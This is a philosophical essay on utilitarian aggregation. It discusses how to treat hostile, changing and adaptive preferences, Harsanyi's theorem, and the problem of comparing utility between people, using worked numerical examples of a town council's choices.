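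Parfit bases the restriction on a view about what benefits a person. A utilitarian needs some such view before adding up benefits, so the restriction is compatible with utilitarianism but does not follow from it. The restriction also does not exclude malicious preferences. Parfit describes someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most prefer a life of causing as much pain as he can without being caught. This preference is about his own life, so the theory implies that such a life would be best for him.

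### Leaving out external preferences

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about how goods and opportunities are distributed to other people. He thought a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences.

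His example is a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour this because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin's rule excludes preferences based on contempt, as well as those of people who want to ban contraception because they morally disapprove of it. It also excludes the preference of a white man who likes to see black people succeed but likes it more when white people do. The white applicant's wish for less competition still counts, so the rule alone does not guarantee that the utilitarian sum will go against segregation.

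The rule also removes preferences that seem harmless. Dworkin would ignore an ascetic's preference to have less of something so that others can have more. Chang points out that if some people enjoy recycling because of their moral convictions, a planner who ignored this benefit would have a reason to make them recycle less. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give the example of an opera singer who performs because she likes pleasing an audience and would not do it for the money alone. If we ignore that pleasure, her performance looks like a waste of her time.

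Chang therefore counts moral preferences only to the extent that they concern the holder's own life. If someone objects to pornography, his preference not to encounter it in public counts, but his preference that other people not read it at home does not. With this change, the sum includes the recyclers' and the singer's preferences but still excludes the parents' preference about the camp.

Dworkin's main argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences count equally, so they must think the Nazi's political theory is false. Dworkin concludes that they contradict themselves if they help to carry it out. Chang replies that there is no strict contradiction, since a utilitarian can reject a theory and still count the satisfaction of those who believe it. But she would then partly be counting political opinions, and would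 harm some people because others hold a view she considers false. The argument would also exclude the preferences of egalitarians who are not utilitarians, and it does not apply to people who simply like their own group better and have no theory about it.

The remaining claim is that preferences based on unequal concern do not fit a method meant to show everyone equal concern. Here, a reason for being a utilitarian becomes a reason not to count some of the preferences that utilitarians usually count. Chang accepts that the result is no longer utilitarian in Sen's sense, because it depends on the source of utility as well as the amount.

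Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, give a milder example. Mr A does not want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They argue that this second desire need not be more important just because it is stronger, since what B reads is not A's business. The economist James Mirrlees suggests ignoring A's unhappiness if he could simply decide not to be unhappy. His reason is closer to utilitarianism, since the total would be highest if B read the book and A stopped minding. Mirrlees's suggestion would not exclude the parents, who cannot simply decide not to care about their son.

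Any such rule can also produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose every resident would personally gain from a pool, but all of them would rather the council spent the money on recycling, purely out of concern for one another. If the council ignores that concern, it builds the pool against everyone's wishes. Chang proposes giving unanimous preferences priority and applying the exclusion only where people disagree.

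### Leaving out malice

Harsanyi's essay in Sen and Williams's collection proposes a narrower exclusion, covering "clearly antisocial preferences" such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. The parents' preference would still count, so the orphan would still lose.

Harsanyi argues that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be heard. In a later note on Parfit's restriction, Harsanyi says that even if remote preferences stay in a person's own utility, they should not enter the social sum. He can draw the same distinction for cruelty, which may satisfy the sadist without giving anyone else a reason to permit it.

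The philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed. He thought no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism repels us because sadists do harm, which the utilitarian sum already includes. A film with actors could satisfy a sadist without hurting anyone, and goodwill towards him seems to be a reason to show it to him. Harsanyi's argument works better against letting him hurt real people, but even there it relies on an idea of what goodwill is, since it doesn't depend on how much pleasure he would get.

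The exclusion may also remove too much. A worker who resents a colleague's higher pay may have a fair complaint, and Harsanyi's list does not distinguish that from spite. It may also fail to exclude the preferences of people who want to keep a minority out of their town and sincerely believe that separation is good for everyone. Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's broader rule and excluded altruistic preferences too. This removes the parents' advantage over the orphan, but it also excludes everything else people want for those they love.

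### Whether hostile preferences will be outweighed

Other utilitarians would count every preference and expect the victims' suffering to outweigh hostile preferences. The philosopher R. M. Hare conceded that if a Nazi's desire not to have Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such a strong desire. Kaplow and Shavell similarly expect a sadist's victims and others to lose more than the sadist gains.

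Chang answers that the desires need not be strong if enough people share them. Suppose a community of 100 people would each lose 1,000 if the government expelled them, a total loss of 100,000. Everyone else mildly prefers them gone and would gain 0.1 per person.

| Size of the majority | Its total gain | Effect of expulsion on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | −90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
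| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | +900,000 |

Each member of the majority cares only one ten-thousandth as much as each victim, but expulsion still raises the total once the majority has more than 10,000 members for every victim. Hare seems to have thought such ratios close to fantasy. But it is easy to imagine a country of ten million with a religious community of 100, where the ratio is about 100,000 to one. Counting hostile preferences at a hundredth of their strength only raises the majority needed in this case to 100 million. We have to give such preferences no weight to rule out this result for a majority of any size.

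A better defence would rely on effects that also grow with the population. If one person in a hundred feared that her own group would be next, and this fear lowered her utility by 20, the average loss across the majority would be 0.2, twice the average gain. Expulsion would then lower the total however large the majority was. But the victims' safety would depend on how frightened other people are. If the community is so unusual that nobody else feels threatened, expelling it would still raise the total.

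Hare, like Kaplow and Shavell, also suggests that people may give up their hostile preferences if institutions refuse to satisfy them, which would be better in the long run. Chang replies that we would still oppose genocide even if we knew that the majority would never change its mind.

Hare also argued that our moral intuitions come from ordinary life and may mislead us in extraordinary cases. Even if so, this does not show that they mislead us here, and Chang gives less extraordinary examples. When a government considers restricting immigration or discriminating against gay people, the other costs and benefits may be so evenly balanced that mild prejudice determines the outcome. A utilitarian must then accept that outcome or find a reason outside the sum for excluding the prejudice.

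## Dealing with preferences that change

People sometimes give up their prejudices, and many of their other preferences change over a lifetime. A utilitarian needs one number for each person in each outcome, so she has to decide which of a person's successive preferences that number should represent.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a man named Fernando whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to charity once he retires. Fernando likes the idea now, but he knows that by then he will want the money to go to his children, and he won't be able to reverse the decision.

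Fernando's preferences are mostly about other people, so here is a similar case about someone's own life. Clara is a 25-year-old radical. She can put her savings into a place in a cooperative, where she would live with others and own nothing privately from the age of 65. She expects to be a conservative by then and to want a house of her own. Suppose she prefers the cooperative by 6 points at 25 and will prefer the house by 8 points at 65, and that a point represents the same strength of preference at both ages.

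### Why preferences change

Some preferences change because a person learns something. Ron, the pneumonia patient, would stop preferring medicine B if he learned that it could not cure him.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey modelled such changes by keeping a person's utility for each complete way the world might be fixed. Her utility for an option is the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose a week in Florida is worth 10 to her in good weather and −2 in a hurricane, and a week at home is worth 5. With a 10% chance of a hurricane, the trip is worth

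0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8,

so she prefers to go. If a new forecast raises the chance to 60%, the trip is worth only 2.8, and she prefers to stay at home.

In other cases a person's tastes or values change. Few adults still want what they wanted most as children, and it seems unlikely that this is only because they have learned more about those things. A person may also stop wanting something because she cannot have it, and her new preference is then called an adaptive preference.

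In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that changes in information, or more precisely in prices and income, could explain habits, addictions, fashions and the effects of advertising with little or no change in people's underlying preferences. As a result, economists largely stopped discussing changes of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this explanation probably doesn't cover every case, since models like Jeffrey's work only under fairly strong assumptions. It also notes that appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones, and that people plan ways to restrain their future selves, which makes little sense if only their information will change.

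The problem would be easier if Stigler and Becker were right about Clara. If she became a conservative because she learned that most cooperatives go bankrupt, a utilitarian could count her informed preference. But she might know all the facts at both ages, and care more about equality at 25 and more about privacy at 65. In that case, more information would not settle which preference to count.

### Counting only present preferences

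Richard Brandt saw changing desires as a serious problem for a utilitarian who counts satisfied desires. He thought it would be strange for a man to base decisions about his own life partly on what he wanted ten years ago. Hare gave the example of his boyhood ambition to drive a train. If someone had offered him the job when he was about to start a PhD in Greek literature, it is hard to see why the boy's wish should have counted.

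Harsanyi answers Brandt by making a person's utility depend only on her present preferences, whether actual or informed. The future still counts, because people have present preferences about it. At 25, Clara is better off by this measure if she can expect to live in the cooperative, so she should sign.

If someone asks Clara again at 65, Harsanyi's rule favours the house. That may be acceptable for a single decision made at one time. But a utilitarian wants to rank whole lives, and the rule reverses its ranking of the two lives as Clara gets older, though nothing in either life has changed.

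The rule that only present preferences count also gives a result that many people find hard to accept in cases of deathbed conversion. In a case that Pettigrew develops from Brandt, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has always wanted to face death without the comfort of religion. When he is dying, he is terrified and wants a priest. The rule implies that he should send for one. Brandt suggested ignoring Bill's new desire because it is not "ideal". Pettigrew replies that Brandt ignores Bill's past desires as well, so there would be no desires left on which to base the decision.

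Pettigrew thinks that Bill is tempted to act against his values, which have not really changed, like someone who reaches for another chocolate while still caring more about his health. Brenda, by contrast, converts after returning day after day to look at Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and is fatally injured on her way home. It seems reasonable for her to ask for a priest. The distinction is convincing, but someone at Bill's bedside would have very little time to find out whether his values had changed or he was only tempted to act against them.

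### Counting each preference at the time it is held

Hare proposed counting only what people want now for the present and what they will want in the future for that future time. On this view, what Clara wants at 25 for her life at 65 doesn't count, and she should keep her savings for the house.

This works well for another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love to go today, but he probably won't enjoy it at ninety, so he should keep the £50.

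Hare's rule works less well for ideals. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) says that he wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then and no longer cares. Clara may likewise want to live by her principles even if she no longer believes in them. Hare's rule treats her preference like Erik's preference for the trip, although Erik has no reason to want the trip if he will not enjoy it.

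Sometimes a person's choice determines what they will want. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can either teach at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever he chooses, he will come to prefer it. If we judge both lives by the preferences he ends up with, teaching is the better life for him only if he chooses it. He cannot use this rule to decide, because he would have to know his choice before applying it.

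Parfit noticed the same problem in choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He would not regret either choice. He solves the problem by comparing how strong the preferences would be. If he would be very glad to have stayed at home but only mildly glad to have gone out, the evening with *King Lear* is better for him.

Bykvist shows that the details matter. The table below applies one of his sets of numbers to a woman who is thinking of getting married. A positive number means she is in favour of a life, a negative number means she is against it, and zero means she is indifferent.

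| | Her attitude to the single life | Her attitude to the married life |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays single | 0 | −2 |
| If she marries | 8 | 6 |

She prefers the single life whether she is single (0 against −2) or married (8 against 6), so the single life seems better for her. But she would be indifferent to her life if she were single and would like it if she were married, so it also seems that the married life is good for her and the single life is not. The two conclusions cannot both be right, because a life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is.

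Bykvist gives up the first conclusion. He thinks that how good a life is for a person does not depend on how she would feel about it if she never led it. In his view, we should compare her attitude to each life while she is living it, which is 0 for the single life and 6 for the married one. This requires measuring the attitudes of two possible versions of her on the same scale. Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay constant within each life, so his method can compare a life in which Clara is always a radical with one in which she is always a conservative. It has no rule for combining her attitudes when she is first one and then the other.

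In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood tests this kind of view by imagining an offer from a billionaire. You would move to a city you don't like, take up a career that doesn't interest you, and never see your friends or family again. You would also take a drug that gradually made you want the new life and stop missing your old one. In the end, you would have far more of what you wanted than if you had stayed.

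Heathwood believes the new life would be better for you, but he would still turn it down. He does not think this is irrational, because people can rationally aim at something besides their own greatest good. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a similar pill and suggests instead that taking it could be worse for people who would rather honour their existing attachments.

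A utilitarian cannot accept Heathwood's view as easily. If the new life is better for each person, she has a reason to want everyone to accept the offer. A government, or a machine that learns what people like, could then raise total utility by changing what people want instead of giving them what they want now. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give some weight to the preferences people have before the change.

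### Giving past and future preferences a weight

Pettigrew's own method does this. It takes a weighted average of the utilities that a person's past, present and future selves assign to an outcome. When she is unsure what will happen, it also averages over the possibilities. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_i α_i U_i(s),

where P(s) is the probability of situation s if she does a, U_i(s) is the utility of s for her self at time i, and α_i is the weight of that self. In Pettigrew's full version, the weights can differ between situations.

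Suppose Clara is sure how her views will develop, and gives a weight of α to her present self and 1 − α to her self at 65. She should choose the cooperative if

6α − 8(1 − α) > 0,

which means that α has to be more than 4/7, or about 57%. With equal weights, she should keep her savings for the house.

Pettigrew places very few limits on how a person weights the values of her different selves, and he thinks the limits he does find are closer to moral requirements than rational ones. He doesn't require equal weights, because they might make her feel alienated from her own decisions. *Choosing for changing selves I* describes the present self as deciding for a group of selves. The present self is obliged to consider the others' values, but may be allowed to give its own a bit more weight.

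Pettigrew also argues that past selves can count. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but her late grandmother, who gave up a great deal for her education, wanted her to go. If Roshni decides to go because of this, few people would say she has made a mistake. Similarly, if Clara goes without holidays for years to pay for the cooperative, she might reasonably feel at 65 that she owes it to her younger self to live there.

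He suggests giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present self, for example by shared memories or values. The idea comes from Parfit, who argued that such connections often matter more than being the same person. John Rawls, by contrast, held that rationality requires equal concern for all parts of one's life.

Even if Clara at 65 is almost another person, that is a poor reason for a utilitarian to discount her later preferences, whatever Clara may do when she decides for herself. A utilitarian should count the older Clara as fully as anyone else. Pettigrew offers his method as a guide for people making their own choices, and a council that used it to measure well-being would have to choose the weights itself.

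### Preferences about a life as a whole

Parfit recommends counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. He imagines injecting someone with a drug that makes her wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful. Going without it would be very painful, but he gives her a free supply for life, so she can always satisfy the desire at once.

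If we add up all her satisfied desires, the drug makes her life much better. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 5, and her frustrated wish not to be addicted subtracts 1 a day. She gains 4 a day, or 1,460 a year. Parfit finds it implausible that the drug makes her life better. She would rather not become addicted, and afterwards she would rather be cured. She formed these global preferences with the morning desires already taken into account.

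A simpler solution might be to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because someone in terrible pain would also prefer not to have his desire for it to stop. If we ignored that desire, we would have to say that the pain was not bad for him.

Heathwood doubts that the drug is a good counterexample. On Parfit's account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while she is having it, so the injection could hardly be neutral. Since her supply is guaranteed and the drug has no ill effects, her craving resembles a daily craving for coffee. Heathwood adds that the user could also consider each morning's injection as a whole, so it is unclear why her desire for it isn't global too.

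Even if Parfit is right about the drug, Clara's case is harder. The addict wants to be free of the drug both before and after she takes it. But at 25 Clara wants a life in which she stays true to her principles, and at 65 she may want one in which she grew out of them. Both preferences are about her life as a whole, so we still have to choose between them.

### Preferences that fit poor options

Jon Elster's essay *Sour Grapes*, on utilitarianism and the origin of people's wants, takes its title from a fable in which a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If we take the fox's preference at face value, he loses nothing by going without the grapes, so there is no reason to lower the branch for him. Yet he might eat them happily if someone did.

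The problem is more serious when people adapt to deprivation. Suppose a woman grew up in a village where girls didn't go to school. The village now offers a free reading course, but she doesn't apply, says she has no use for it and seems fairly content. Her choices, answers and reported feelings all agree, so comparing them won't reveal a problem. If she scores a place on the course at 2, and a man who has always expected an education scores it at 6, giving him the place produces the larger sum. Maximizing the sum would therefore give less to people with lower expectations.

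A utilitarian who measures feelings instead of preferences faces the same difficulty. According to the Encyclopedia, critics say this approach too readily accepts arrangements in which people are happy despite being oppressed or deprived.

People often have good reasons to adapt their preferences when their options are limited. A runner who can no longer run may lose interest in races and come to love chess, and a man of fifty may stop hoping to be a professional dancer and enjoy teaching instead. It would be perverse to treat their new lives as failures because they once wanted something else. Everyone also forms preferences within some limits, so if we refused to count any preference that someone formed because her options were limited, we would have few left to count.

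Overruling the woman in the village would also be disrespectful. We would be treating her view of her own life as a symptom of her upbringing, while accepting the man's view as his own. We might also have misunderstood her. Perhaps she would love to read but expects the course to cause a quarrel with her family. Her refusal is then a sensible choice between poor options, and we can learn little from it about what she would want if her family didn't mind.

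Another possible test is whether a person keeps a preference when they know where it came from. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras he has to sell. After he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them. He remembers why he came to like them and decides not to act on the preference. If the woman thought about her upbringing and lost her indifference to reading, we would have a similar reason not to rely on it. But even if she remained indifferent, she might still have wanted to read if she had grown up in a fairer village.

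### Patients' ratings and the public's

A health service faces the same question when it measures how bad an illness is. It can ask patients, who may have adapted to the illness, or the public, who have to imagine it. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health), patients rate a year with a certain disability at 0.8 and the public rates it at 0.5.

| Benefit to one person | Patients' rating | Public's rating |
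|---|---|---|
| A cure, for each year | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| An extra year of life with the disability | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The patients' rating makes a cure look less valuable, but it makes extending their lives look more valuable. A health service that used the public's rating would spend more on cures and less on keeping disabled people alive. Each rating favours patients in only one of these respects, so the service can't just pick the one that seems kinder to them.

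The right choice depends on why the ratings differ. If patients feel better than other people imagine, the public underestimates how far people adapt. If patients feel no better but have lowered their standards for calling a day good, a hedonist should adjust the patients' answers. If patients have come to care less about walking and more about friends, the facts do not settle the choice, because patients and the public are judging the same life by different values.

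Researchers can separate some of these explanations by following the same people before and after they become disabled. They can ask people how they feel in the moment, how satisfied they are overall, and what they now care about. The same approach would help with unemployment. If someone's satisfaction recovers while she is still out of work, it matters whether she enjoys her days more or has stopped expecting to enjoy them.

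### Choosing to become someone with other preferences

The woman in the village could attend the course for a month and then decide. But learning to read may change what she values, so her later answer may not reveal what she wanted all along. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change people this deeply "transformative". Someone deciding whether to have one can't know beforehand what it will be like, and it may change the preferences she would use to judge it.

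Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He values time with his friends and knows he would have less of it as a parent. But he has watched friends become parents and begin to value time with their children more. If he adopted, his values might change to suit his new life. He doesn't know whether to decide by the values he has now or the ones he would acquire.

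He could ask parents how things turned out for them, and treat their answers as evidence about how he would feel. This helps with the first problem, though he may differ from the people he asks. It doesn't help with the second, because the parents judge by the values that parenthood gave them.

Knowing that one will be glad of a choice afterwards is also not enough to justify it. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. A child she conceives now would very likely develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there will be no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child so much that she would not exchange it for the healthy one she could have had. She would then be glad that she had not waited, but that is no reason to conceive now.

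## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Suppose the council has corrected its residents' mistakes, left out any hostile preferences and decided what to do about preferences that change. It still has only a ranking of the options for each resident, and it cannot add rankings. It has to find out how strongly each resident prefers one option to another, and then how the strength of one resident's preferences compares with that of another's.

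Suppose also that the town now has three options. P is the swimming pool, R is the bus route, and Q is a compromise with a smaller pool and an hourly minibus. Ana and Cleo both like P best and R least. Ben likes R best and P least.

### Turning a ranking into numbers

The council can measure the gaps with a standard gamble, a method based on work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. An interviewer asks Ana to choose between Q for certain and a gamble that gives her P with probability p and R otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and Q when p is close to 0. The interviewer varies p until she is indifferent.

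Suppose this happens at 90%. The interviewer gives P the number 1 and R the number 0. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so

u(Q) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Cleo is indifferent at 40%, so her utility for Q is 0.4. She ranks the options in the same order as Ana, but Ana values the compromise nearly as much as the pool, while Cleo values it closer to the bus route. Ben is indifferent between Q and a gamble with a 40% chance of R and a 60% chance of P.

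| | P (pool) | Q (compromise) | R (bus route) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The method works only if a person's ranking of gambles is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions. If she ranks one outcome between two others, some gamble on those two must be as good to her as the one in the middle. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles must not change which of them she prefers. People who choose Gambles 1 and 4 in the Allais paradox violate this last condition.

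The interviewer picked 0 and 1 for convenience. Scores of 10 for R, 28 for Q and 30 for P would describe Ana equally well, because a 90% chance of 30 and a 10% chance of 10 also average 28. But squaring her original scores would misrepresent her preferences. Q would get 0.81, which wrongly implies that she is indifferent between Q and an 81% chance of P with a 19% chance of R.

Harsanyi (2008) shows in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the gaps between a person's utilities also correspond to choices. A person gains more by moving from A to A′ than from B to B′ exactly when she prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to a coin toss between B′ and A. For example, Ana gains more by moving from R to Q than from Q to P, so she would rather have Q for certain than toss a coin between P and R.

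### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham told his readers to add up everyone's good, but he did not explain why they should add rather than combine the numbers in some other way. In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that he thought supplied the reason. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it, the theorem takes a fixed group of people and makes three assumptions:

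- Each person's ranking of gambles, from better to worse for that person, meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The overall ranking, which says which gambles are better all things considered, meets them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that some weighted sum of people's utilities represents the overall ranking:

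W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where every weight a is positive.

The proof starts from the third assumption. If two gambles are equally good for each person, each is at least as good as the other overall, so they are equally good overall. The value of an option therefore depends only on the list of utilities it gives people.

Now consider a coin toss between P and R. It gives Ana, Ben and Cleo an expected utility of 0.5 each. Suppose another plan, S, would give each of them 0.5 for certain. All three are indifferent between S and the coin toss, so the two are equally good overall. But the overall ranking also values a gamble at the average of its outcomes, so

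W(S) = ½W(P) + ½W(R).

The same reasoning works for other options and probabilities. W must therefore be linear in people's utilities, with no bonus for equality and no extra weight for large gains. This makes W a weighted sum of those utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The third assumption lets us choose positive weights, because a gain for one person that leaves nobody else worse off must raise W.

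Each assumption has critics. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether the overall ranking should meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose two patients would gain equally from the only dose of a drug, and their gains have equal weight. Harsanyi's theorem implies that tossing a coin for the dose is no better than handing it to one of them, though many people think the toss is fairer.

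The third assumption seems harder to reject, but people can agree on an option for incompatible reasons. Broome imagines a valley where a river will soon flood one side or the other, ruining the farmers on that side and making the others rich. The government could prevent the flood, which would leave everyone modestly prosperous. Each farmer expects the river to flood the opposite side, so they all prefer to take the risk. Broome thinks preventing the flood is still better, since half of them are sure to be ruined otherwise. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem only because it uses one set of probabilities for everyone.

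### Whether the numbers measure well-being

Even someone who accepts all three assumptions may doubt that the theorem supports utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the theorem is about sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarians add up well-being. The two measures may rank outcomes in the same order for each person but differ on how much better one outcome is than another.

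Suppose the compromise would leave Ana's well-being halfway between what it would be with the bus route and what it would be with the pool. If she hates taking chances, she might still refuse any gamble with less than a 90% chance of the pool. Her score of 0.9 would then reflect her caution as well as her well-being, and a utilitarian should count 0.5 for her instead.

Sen thought that people can talk about welfare without meaning these utilities. In a dialogue he wrote, one speaker asks what numbers other than these utilities could represent, and the other replies that they reflect his own views of people's welfare, reached by introspection. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen accepted the theorem as a mathematical achievement but called it "primarily a representation theorem", a result about how numbers can represent a ranking rather than about utilitarianism itself. They add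 that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept his criticism without examining it further, and that those who used utilitarian methods did little to answer it.

Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to choose policies by maximizing a sum of these utilities while refusing to call them a measure of welfare. He called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves points out that this reply misses Sen's question, which was whether the utilities do measure welfare. But she thinks Harsanyi was right not to worry about it.

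Greaves compares well-being to the size of a cubic package. Everyone can see which of two packages is bigger, but in ordinary usage "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. She suggests that before the 1940s the word "well-being" was unclear in the same way about how much better one life is than another. Broome similarly doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of amounts of good. If they are right, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning rather than confusing two quantities. He then showed that, on this meaning, the overall good is a weighted sum.

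In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark considers a related reply by Broome and Mathias Risse. He concedes that they identify a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think their reply settles the moral question.

I find Greaves's defence convincing for someone who counts satisfied preferences, because it is hard to say what else the gaps between preferences could be. It is weaker for a hedonist, who has another way to determine those gaps. If Ana could rate how she felt through a year with each option, we could add up the ratings over time and check whether Q is 0.9 or 0.5. Greaves discusses hedonist measures based on steps of happiness or on brain activity, but says they depend on doubtful assumptions or unsettled science.

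### The missing weight

Even if we accept the three residents' scores, we still need the weights in Harsanyi's sum. If a unit of Cleo's utility is worth the same as a unit of Ana's, the best option depends on how much a unit of Ben's is worth.

| Worth of Ben's unit | P | Q | R | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as Ana's | 2 | 1.7 | 1 | P |
| Twice as much | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | Q |
| Three times as much | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | R |

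If Ben's unit is worth k of Ana's, the totals are 2 for the pool (P), 1.3 + 0.4k for the compromise (Q) and k for the bus route (R). The pool has the highest total if k is below 1.75, the compromise if k is between 1.75 and about 2.17, and the bus route if k is higher. The council doesn't need an exact value of k, because it can build the pool if every reasonable method puts k well below 1.75.

Sen and Weymark's objection matters here too. If Ana's score for the compromise is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the compromise gets only 0.9 + 0.4k and doesn't win at any value of k.

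Nobody's choices reveal k. If we double Ben's scores to 0, 0.8 and 2, all his choices stay the same, and he is still indifferent between Q and a 40% chance of R. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the general point that choices are not enough to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports only a weighted sum. Some later versions of the theorem also assume that it makes no difference who has which utility, which makes the weights equal. But to use that assumption, the council would first have to know whether to score Ben's best option as 1 or 2.

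We could find k by comparing how well off people are. Harsanyi points out that two such comparisons are enough to link two cardinal scales, just as the freezing and boiling points of water link Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose we knew that Ana with the bus route is as well off as Ben with the pool, and that Ana with the pool is as well off as Ben with the compromise. Then a gain of 1 for Ana equals a gain of 0.4 for Ben, so k is 2.5 and the bus route wins. But it is hard to find out whether two people are equally well off.

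### Robbins's denial

Doubts about comparing different people's utilities are as old as utilitarianism. Bentham remarked that one man's happiness will never be another's, so "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, 2009). Jevons saw no way to "compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another" (quoted in Narens and Luce, 1983).

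Later economists made such comparisons anyway. Edgeworth and Arthur Pigou argued that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more money she has. They concluded that a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and that, other things equal, taxing the rich to help the poor raises total utility. According to Murray Rothbard's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, economists kept arguing this way until the British economist Lionel Robbins stopped them in the 1930s.

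Robbins saw that the argument starts by comparing what one person gets from a dollar at two incomes, but ends by comparing what two different people get from it. If a rich man insists that he gets more out of every dollar than poor people do, his choices cannot prove him wrong. Robbins thought no other observation could either, because nobody can look into another person's mind. He concluded that an economist who compares different people's utilities is making an ethical judgment.

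After Robbins, many economists limited themselves to recommending changes that help some people and harm nobody. This doesn't help the council choose, because Ben ranks the three options in the opposite order to Ana and Cleo, so any move from one option to another harms someone.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng replies that some comparisons are obvious. If you fell into boiling water, you would lose far more than he would from an ant bite. Greaves and Lederman's example is that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference was larger than a child's gain from an extra scoop of ice cream. Anyone who accepts Robbins's argument must say that observation supports neither judgment.

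I think these examples show that Robbins went too far, since we have about as much evidence for the comparisons in them as for anything else about other minds. But those comparisons involve enormous differences, and the council has to make a finer one. It has to know whether Ben's unit is worth 1.5 or 2.5 of Ana's. Asking the residents how happy each option would make them may not help, because people use happiness scales differently.

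### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi thought that people could make finer comparisons by using what they know about human psychology. Ben and Ana have different tastes, but their genes, upbringing and experience explain the difference. If r stands for all the psychological characteristics that affect a person's utility, and x for his circumstances, then

U(x) = V(x, r),

where the function V is the same for everyone. Someone who knew V could calculate Ben's utility and Ana's on one scale.

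Nobody knows V, so Harsanyi suggests estimating it by imagination. A councillor should picture living in Ben's circumstances with Ben's attitudes, then in Ana's circumstances with Ana's attitudes, and ask herself which she would prefer. She should set her own tastes aside as far as she can.

She could use gambles to find the weight. Suppose she imagines having a one-third chance of living as Ben and a two-thirds chance of living as Ana. If she is indifferent between the pool and the bus route at these odds, then a third of Ben's gain from the bus route equals two thirds of Ana's gain from the pool, so Ben's unit is worth twice Ana's. It doesn't matter which of them is better off to begin with, because her chance of being each person is the same under both options.

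Harsanyi also used this idea in a second argument for utilitarianism. He said that someone with an equal chance of being each person in society would choose the option with the highest average utility. For a fixed group of people, that is also the option with the highest total.

Harsanyi admits the councillor can never remove her biases completely. He compares her to a historian with strong political views, who can still come reasonably close to objectivity by trying. He expects more trouble with cultural tastes. If some people claim to love a form of abstract art he doesn't enjoy, he may not be able to tell whether they enjoy it deeply or are deceiving themselves. But he thinks few public decisions depend on such cases, and that people comparing the same two individuals will usually reach similar conclusions.

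Hausman raises a more basic objection in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). The councillor might prefer to be Ben because she finds his life nobler, which does not make him better off. If she instead prefers to be Ben because she believes he is better off, her preference relies on the comparison it was supposed to provide. Psychological laws don't solve this, because they could explain why Ben came to prefer the bus route but not how well satisfied he would be with it on a scale he shares with Ana.

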